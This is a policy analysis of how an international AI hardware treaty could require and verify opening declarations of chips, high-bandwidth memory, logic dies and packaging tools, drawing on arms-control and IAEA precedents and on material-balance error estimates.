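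Baseline declarations go back at least to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties supplied inventories of their capital ships. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites this precedent. HBM would be much easier than a battleship to leave off an inventory, because 2 million stacks weigh less than two tonnes. In storage they use no electricity and give off no heat, so a party could keep them in any dry warehouse.

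### What a declaration would have to list

An opening declaration would have to cover finished AI chips and also the scarce parts and machines that could become more chips later.

| Goods | What a party would record |
|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Model, serial number, location, and whether the chip works |
| Loose HBM | Generation, capacity per stack, number of stacks, location |
| Logic dies | Design, maker, and number of working and untested dies, including those on uncut wafers |
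| Installed tools | Model, serial number, factory and production step |
| Tools in storage | Model, serial number, warehouse and intended factory |

The declaration would also need a rule for goods that fall between headings, such as memory stacks already inside a packaging plant. Otherwise a party could shift them from one heading to another around the day of the count.

Inspectors could count some items less accurately than others. A Huawei Ascend 910C uses two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the number of chips a party could make from hidden parts depends on which part would run out first. Making 250,000 of these chips from two million hidden stacks would also take 500,000 dies. If inspectors could account for nearly every die, they could accept a less accurate count of memory.

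The dies would be easier for China to replace. SMIC's 7-nanometer line, as it stood in early 2025, could make 500,000 good dies in about seven weeks, so an inspector who arrived at SMIC two months late could miss all of them.

### What current proposals ask for

Most published proposals would have parties declare finished chips and then monitor the factories for new ones. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a directory of who owns each AI chip, so that inspectors can draw a random sample and be confident that no secret stockpiles exist. Records would begin at the chip factory, and whoever last held a missing wafer or die would be responsible for it, which comes close to accounting for components. But these records would start only when monitoring does, so they would leave out dies a party already has. Shavit also concedes that companies had already sold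 hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023 and that governments might be unable to find them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries report the data centers that house AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry, with inspectors visiting to check a random sample. Important machines, such as those for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, would also be tracked to prevent secret chip production, but the initial registry contains only finished chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes less detailed declarations, in which organizations would report the large computing clusters they own and how they use them. A registry of individual chips is optional. The framework covers clusters of thousands of chips and leaves out unassembled parts.

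The MIRI draft is the most specific. Each party would submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. A cluster counts if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes. Ten 910Cs, which contain 80 HBM2E stacks in total, reach that memory limit. A party could hold 2 million loose stacks, 25,000 times as many, without having to register any of them, because a loose stack is not an AI chip.

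Under other articles of the draft, inspectors would monitor the production of HBM and logic dies, as well as packaging and testing, and the two governments leading the agreement would have to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment. The definition of that equipment includes packaging tools, so it should cover bonders. Parties would also need permission to salvage parts from discarded chips, which would cover the trade in desoldered HBM. These rules apply to what people make, move or take apart after the treaty begins. Neither the article on chip registers nor the one on production requires an opening inventory of memory or tools.

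Two less prominent proposals each go further in one respect. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes a hardware report modeled on the itemized lists that nuclear plants send to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons. The report would include HBM only as part of the hardware in use at a data center. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical treaty under which parties declare the locations and specifications of AI chips and of the machines that make them. That wording could cover a bonder in a crate, though a narrow reading of "make" might exclude it.

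*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but none of the eleven kinds of measure it lists for controlling new hardware is an inventory of loose memory or stored tools. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors control all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. This is right only if the first search also covers components, because a party with hidden memory, dies and a packaging line could otherwise keep making chips that no inspector had seen.

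The best argument for leaving components out of baseline declarations is that HBM has to go through a packaging line before it can be used. If inspectors watched every plant able to mount HBM beside a processor, undeclared stacks could not be packaged undetected. But Chinese firms have been buying packaging machines as well as memory, and the fewer chips a treaty is meant to detect, the smaller the plants inspectors have to find.

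### How far a calculation can reveal hidden memory

Inspectors can use a material balance to test a declaration without finding where undeclared stock is stored. They add acquisitions to the opening stock, subtract use and losses, and compare the result with what they count. The IAEA does this for uranium and plutonium, and calls any difference "material unaccounted for."

Suppose that China acquired 13 million stacks, the figure Patel and colleagues published, and had used 11 million when the treaty began. The 11 million is only an illustration, and so is the assumption that each figure has an independent standard error of 10 percent. The stock left over is 2 million stacks. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the error in that remainder is

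√(1.3² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.7 million stacks.

The party would have enough memory for roughly 250,000 910Cs, with a standard error of about 210,000. The range within two standard errors runs from zero to 5.4 million stacks, enough for about 675,000 chips. A declaration of no leftover memory would be only 1.2 standard errors from the estimate, which is much too close to justify an accusation.

The error is large because it depends on how much memory passed through the country, not on how much remains. Better data on one side of the calculation would help less than one might expect:

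| Error in acquisitions | Error in use | Error in remaining stacks | Error in 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.70 million | 213,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.30 million | 163,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.11 million | 138,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.17 million | 21,000 |

The assumption that the errors are independent is also optimistic, because the party being checked supplies much of the information on how much memory it has used. If it wants to hide memory, it will overstate that amount, and an overstatement of 10 percent would hide 1.1 million stacks.

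Overstating packaging losses would be the easiest way to hide memory stacks from a declaration. If 75 percent of packages work, 11 million stacks yield working chips containing 8.25 million. If the true rate is 80 percent, Huawei needed only 10.3 million stacks to make the same chips. Declaring 75 percent would then hide about 700,000 stacks, enough for some 86,000 910Cs before packaging losses. The companies had no reason to keep every failed package, so inspectors may find little physical evidence either way.

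Inspectors might still detect the hidden chips once they were running. For running finished models, 250,000 910Cs would be equivalent to about 150,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can usually spot a data center with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks much like that of a hospital or supermarket. A party could divide the hidden chips among 150 sites of that size, but it would have to operate them all without anyone revealing them.

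Uncertainty on this scale already exists for finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and it has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, estimate that investigators could probably trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The illustrative stockpile of hidden memory would increase that number by a quarter.

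### Stored tools and future production

If one bonder makes 189,000 good stacks a year, as estimated above, ten hidden bonders would match a hidden stockpile of 2 million stacks in about 13 months and make 5.7 million in three years. A declaration that missed the bonders would therefore become less accurate every year, even if it listed every existing stack correctly.

The bonders would need DRAM dies, and that supply is much harder to hide than the machines. Ten bonders would use about 22 million dies a year. Every die would need through-silicon vias (TSVs), so the owner could not substitute ordinary memory dies. Monitoring a few DRAM factories would cut off that supply while the treaty was in force.

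Hidden tools are most dangerous if a party plans to leave. The MIRI draft provides for 12 months' notice of withdrawal, which is longer than it takes to validate some new tools. A party that began installing stored machines when it gave notice could have some of them running by the time it was free to use them. Scher and colleagues would make equipment transfers harder to approve than chip sales because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. A country that bought the equipment before joining could do the same without approval.

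If a party declares its stored machines, checking them takes little work. An inspector can put a numbered seal on the crate and return to see whether the seal is intact. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. Installed machines take more work to check because they are supposed to be running, and inspectors would need to know what they were making.

### Goods that a party was never supposed to have

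Chinese firms bought most of their HBM2E lawfully and would have little to fear from declaring it. Declaring the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through a go-between, or the HBM that smugglers brought in after the ban, would be riskier. A full declaration would show American investigators how much got past the controls. Serial numbers could lead them to the distributors and shell companies involved, some of which may still be in business. The supplier could face penalties too, even if it had not known who the buyer was.

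Huawei might also want to keep the route open in case the treaty collapsed. That gives a company a reason to hide goods from its own government, which could then submit a false declaration in good faith.

Finished chips pose the same problem, because a teardown can identify who made the dies. A party that declared Ascend chips with TSMC dies and let foreign inspectors handle them would provide evidence of the original violation.

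A treaty could let parties declare quantities without explaining where the goods came from. That would remove much of the fear of declaring, but inspectors could not then compare the declaration with the seller's records, one of the few independent tests of whether it is complete.

### Equipment moved before the treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The Soviet Union showed how a party can prepare for a baseline without breaking any rule. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in November 1990, limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles and 20,000 artillery pieces between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 such weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

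The move was legal, but Western governments complained that it defeated the purpose of the treaty. In June 1991 Moscow promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals (6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces), less than a third of the number it had moved.

Before signing the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the Soviet Union moved tanks east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. A party to an AI hardware treaty could instead keep hardware in a category the treaty doesn't count. If the treaty counts only finished chips, a party can delay packaging and keep its memory and dies apart until after the count. It could also leave chips with a company in a country that has not joined. Western governments could see the Soviet tanks by satellite and raise the matter before ratifying the treaty, which would be harder to do with stored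 chips and components.

### How inspectors reconstructed South Africa's uranium stock

South Africa is the best precedent for checking a stockpile that a country built up in secret. It dismantled its nuclear weapons and melted the uranium into ingots before signing a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in September 1991. It declared the uranium but did not mention the weapons. Member states asked the agency to check whether the declaration was complete.

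In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections compiled by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, inspectors explain that a declaration is correct if the declared goods exist and complete if there are no others. Weighing the ingots could show only whether the declaration was correct.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the reconstruction. The main plant had produced highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, with a break of almost two years. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records, which the inspectors considered insufficient. They then obtained the plant's accounts, figures for its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a second enrichment plant and a history of imports. They compared these records with one another, took samples, and looked most closely at periods when production had fluctuated.

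The material balance alone did not work. At both enrichment plants, the inspectors found an apparent discrepancy in uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. This was probably because nobody had carefully measured the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, which the plant's managers thought was worth little. Ruined chip packages could cause the same problem in a material balance for HBM.

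One inspector instead worked out how much highly enriched uranium the main plant could have made by going through 15 years of operations with a hand calculator. He did not know the declared amount until he had finished, according to PNNL. The inspectors also had the FBI and other agencies test samples of the paperwork, and the tests supported the dates. The agency concluded that the declared stock was consistent with the records and found no evidence that anything was missing, though it warned that such old data was difficult to evaluate.

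South Africa had kept records going back 15 years, although the rules required only five. It also let inspectors go wherever they asked. But it refused to identify the foreign suppliers of some imported uranium, and it withheld the shipping documents. A treaty would have the same gap if it let Huawei declare its memory without saying who had sold it.

Even with this cooperation, the work took years. According to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *在南非的核查*, President de Klerk revealed on March 24, 1993, 18 months after the safeguards agreement, that South Africa had built seven nuclear devices and later destroyed them. The IAEA added weapons experts to its team and widened the investigation. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that checks on low-enriched uranium production continued after the agency had reported on the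 weapons.

Outsiders still have only a rough figure for South Africa's stock of highly enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) put it at 700 to 750 kilograms at the end of 2014. An uncertainty of a few percent is impressive given the stock's history, but the uranium came from a handful of plants under one operator, whereas Chinese HBM went through many buyers, some of them shell companies that may no longer exist.

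### Gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration

Declarations can work well when governments want them to. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, by Scher and colleagues' count, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American military action and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Other countries removed and destroyed these, finishing in early 2016. In April 2017, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators working for the United Nations and the convention's inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible, which meant that destroying the declared stockpile had not eliminated Syria's chemical weapons.

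The inspectorate set up a team in 2014 to look into gaps in Syria's declaration. Over the next ten years the team raised 26 issues, and 19 were still open at the end of 2024. Syria repeatedly amended the declaration, often after inspectors found something it did not explain.

South Africa and Syria had similar duties to declare but produced very different results. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it, while Syria wanted to keep some of its capability. Negotiators of a treaty on AI hardware should plan for a party somewhere between the two, willing to declare most of its stock but tempted to hold back a reserve in case others cheat.

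### An earlier cut-off date

Negotiators could account for goods bought or moved ahead of a treaty by setting the baseline at a date before the negotiations. A treaty signed in 2028 could require each party to declare what it held on January 1, 2024, and everything it acquired and used afterwards. A party that moved memory to another country in 2027 would still have to declare it.

The disadvantage is that inspectors would have to reconstruct four years of purchases and use. A longer period means more goods and a larger error, as the calculation with 13 million stacks shows. An inspector who counted 2 million declared stacks at signature with a 1 percent error would be off by 20,000. But a physical count covers only the stacks a party chooses to present, whereas the reconstruction gives at least some idea of how many there should be.

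Beijing might also object that the date was chosen to catch Chinese purchases. The date would have to apply to everyone, and most of the work would fall outside China. Epoch AI attributes only about 1.1 million of the 20.2 million chips in its estimate to China. American cloud companies would have to document far more hardware, including equipment they had already scrapped.

An early baseline date makes sense for a few goods with few sellers, such as HBM and bonders. For everything else, a physical count when the treaty is signed would cost less and probably be more accurate.

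### A freeze while governments negotiate

Governments could instead agree to stop buying or producing the relevant goods while they negotiate. The IAEA verified a freeze in North Korea during the 1990s, though its inspectors told PNNL that they worked in unheated buildings at 30 degrees below zero, without help from their hosts. Those inspectors knew which buildings to watch, but nobody has an equivalent list of warehouses that might contain HBM. Without a baseline, it is also hard to tell whether a stock has grown.

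A freeze would also favor whichever country was ahead when it started, so the other would have reason to refuse or to rush through purchases beforehand. The country that was ahead could then drag out the talks. All three HBM makers are short of supply in 2026, so a halt to deliveries would be expensive for companies that had nothing to do with the treaty.

A less restrictive version would let trade continue but have sellers record every delivery from the first day of talks. This would give inspectors a good record of acquisitions over the period when parties had most reason to stockpile, though it would not prevent stockpiling. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar step in their path to a treaty, which starts with the United States and China tracking hardware and making limited declarations.

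The MIRI draft allows 120 days between a treaty's entry into force and its first declarations, during which the hypothetical memory maker described above could deliver 2.2 million stacks. Scher and colleagues consider having parties declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and smaller ones later, but they note that the extra stages could give a state more opportunities to hide chips. A truck can move loose memory overnight, so a single short deadline for all of it would be better.

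### Sellers' records

Suppliers' sales records are the most promising source because so few companies make HBM. If records from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron reduced the error in estimated acquisitions from 10 percent to 1 percent, the error in the example's remaining stockpile would fall from 1.7 million stacks to 1.1 million. Equally accurate data on use would reduce that error by less. Inspectors could also get the sales records without the stockpiling country's help.

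Several proposals already rely on records like these. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie suggest a census of existing chips based on chipmakers' records. They expect high coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of the chips and have to keep records for export controls. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and let foreign inspectors check samples of them. Their list of companies includes Nvidia and Huawei but no memory manufacturer, though it would be easy to add some. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry to which chipmakers and their suppliers would report production volumes and sales.

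These records show the first buyer of the goods, who may no longer have them, as with the Samsung memory that ended up at Huawei. This matters less for a national baseline than for a criminal case, since inspectors mainly need to know how much entered the country. But the records would still omit sales through distributors in a third country and HBM that arrived inside other products and was later desoldered.

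Sellers may not want to share their sales records, which contain prices and customer names and might reveal violations of export controls. South Korea would have to require Samsung and SK Hynix to cooperate, although its government might not be a leading party to the treaty. An inspectorate could reduce sellers' resistance by asking only for quantities, generations, dates and destination countries.

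### Serial numbers and surprise checks

Serial numbers let inspectors check a large stock by sampling. If 1 percent of the declared items were missing or not as described, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of that size is enough even if the party declares many millions of items.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes doing this remotely through random return requests, in which officials tell a buyer at short notice to send back a particular chip. Nobody currently uses this method to enforce export controls. It would suit loose memory better than working chips, because the owner would not have to take anything out of a server.

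Sampling can show that the entries in a declaration are correct, but not that the declaration is complete, because a sample drawn from the list can't include a hidden stack. Serial numbers would help reveal omissions later if the hidden memory turned up in use. If an inspector opened a chip at a declared data center and found a stack that Samsung sold in 2024 but the party never listed, that would be evidence of an undeclared stockpile. To avoid this, the party would have to keep its hidden memory out of every data center that inspectors visit, which would make the memory less useful, though not useless.

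All of this depends on an identifier that survives packaging and that the owner cannot easily change. For older stacks, the manufacturer would also need to have kept the matching records. A treaty can require both for new HBM, but not for the memory China stockpiled in 2024, which has already left the factory.

### The counting duty in the US license exception

American export law already requires a small material balance for HBM, in which exporters match the stacks sent to an outside packaging plant with those that come back in finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025) requires the exporter to keep its confirmation of the count on file for the bureau. A discrepancy above 1 percent halts shipments. If the exporter cannot explain the discrepancy, it must report to the bureau within 60 days of noticing it, giving the quantities,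 the plant, the end use and the steps it has taken.

The rule is a useful model because someone other than the recipient does the counting, and the consequence is automatic. The exporter also starts with an exact figure, which avoids the large errors that come from estimating years of trade. Plants owned by American or allied companies have the easier duty of confirming in writing that they packaged the memory and sent it to the right designer.

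Packaging losses complicate the count. The exporter counts stacks inside finished chips, so a plant that ruined 5 percent of its packages would exceed the limit every time. A treaty version would have to require the plant to keep ruined packages and let inspectors count the stacks in them. This would also prevent the plant from inventing failures to explain missing stacks.

Under a limit of 1 percent per shipment, a plant that handled 10 million stacks a year could divert nearly 100,000, enough for about 12,500 910Cs, without ever exceeding the limit. Inspectors would therefore need a second limit on the running total of discrepancies. Honest counting mistakes should largely cancel out over a year because they go in both directions, whereas diversion always leaves the count short.

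The license exception covers only new shipments of memory that the exporter already knows about, so it cannot produce a baseline. But it shows that a government considers it practical to count HBM to within 1 percent in ordinary commerce. If both acquisitions and use had been counted that accurately, the error in the illustrative balance would have been 21,000 chips instead of 213,000.

### Amnesty for late declarations

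A treaty could promise not to punish a party that corrects its declaration within a set period. South Africa's admission of its nuclear weapons program shows the benefit. IAEA inspectors told PNNL that the country had more highly enriched uranium than they could attribute to its research reactor, so they would eventually have had to raise the subject themselves. Because the government disclosed the program first, the IAEA could verify its end with South Africa's cooperation.

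Syria's amendments show how a party might abuse such an amnesty. If correcting a declaration carries no penalty, the best strategy is to leave goods out and add them only when inspectors get close. The amnesty should therefore become less generous with time. A party might be allowed to keep anything it declares in the first 120 days, but have to put later additions under seal for a year or two and forfeit anything it adds after an inspector has asked about it.

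For unlawfully acquired goods, the promise would also have to bind American prosecutors and the Commerce Department. Congress might dislike forgiving Huawei for the TSMC dies. The case for forgiveness is that the dies are already in China and prosecution would not bring them back.

Governments could also pay for surrendered goods. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips from owners who come forward, with a lower price for broken chips. At the 2024 contract prices assumed above, 2 million HBM2E stacks would cost about $270 million to $360 million, which is cheap for a treaty of this importance. The owner would want much more during a shortage like the one in 2026, and a well-publicized offer might encourage people to buy memory to sell to the treaty organization.

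### Stock that loses value with age

Older memory becomes less useful as chips improve. One HBM4 stack moves about as much data per second as five HBM2E stacks, so by that measure 2 million HBM2E stacks equal about 400,000 HBM4 stacks. A treaty could count memory in terabytes per second instead of stacks. Inspectors could then focus more on small amounts of new memory than on large amounts of old memory.

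Old stock should stay on the register, even after several years. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so the same chips can train or run more capable models each year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to force treaties to lower their thresholds over time. Scher and colleagues would treat even broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. The same rule should apply to loose HBM2E, because a party that could write off its old memory on paper could easily hide it from inspectors.
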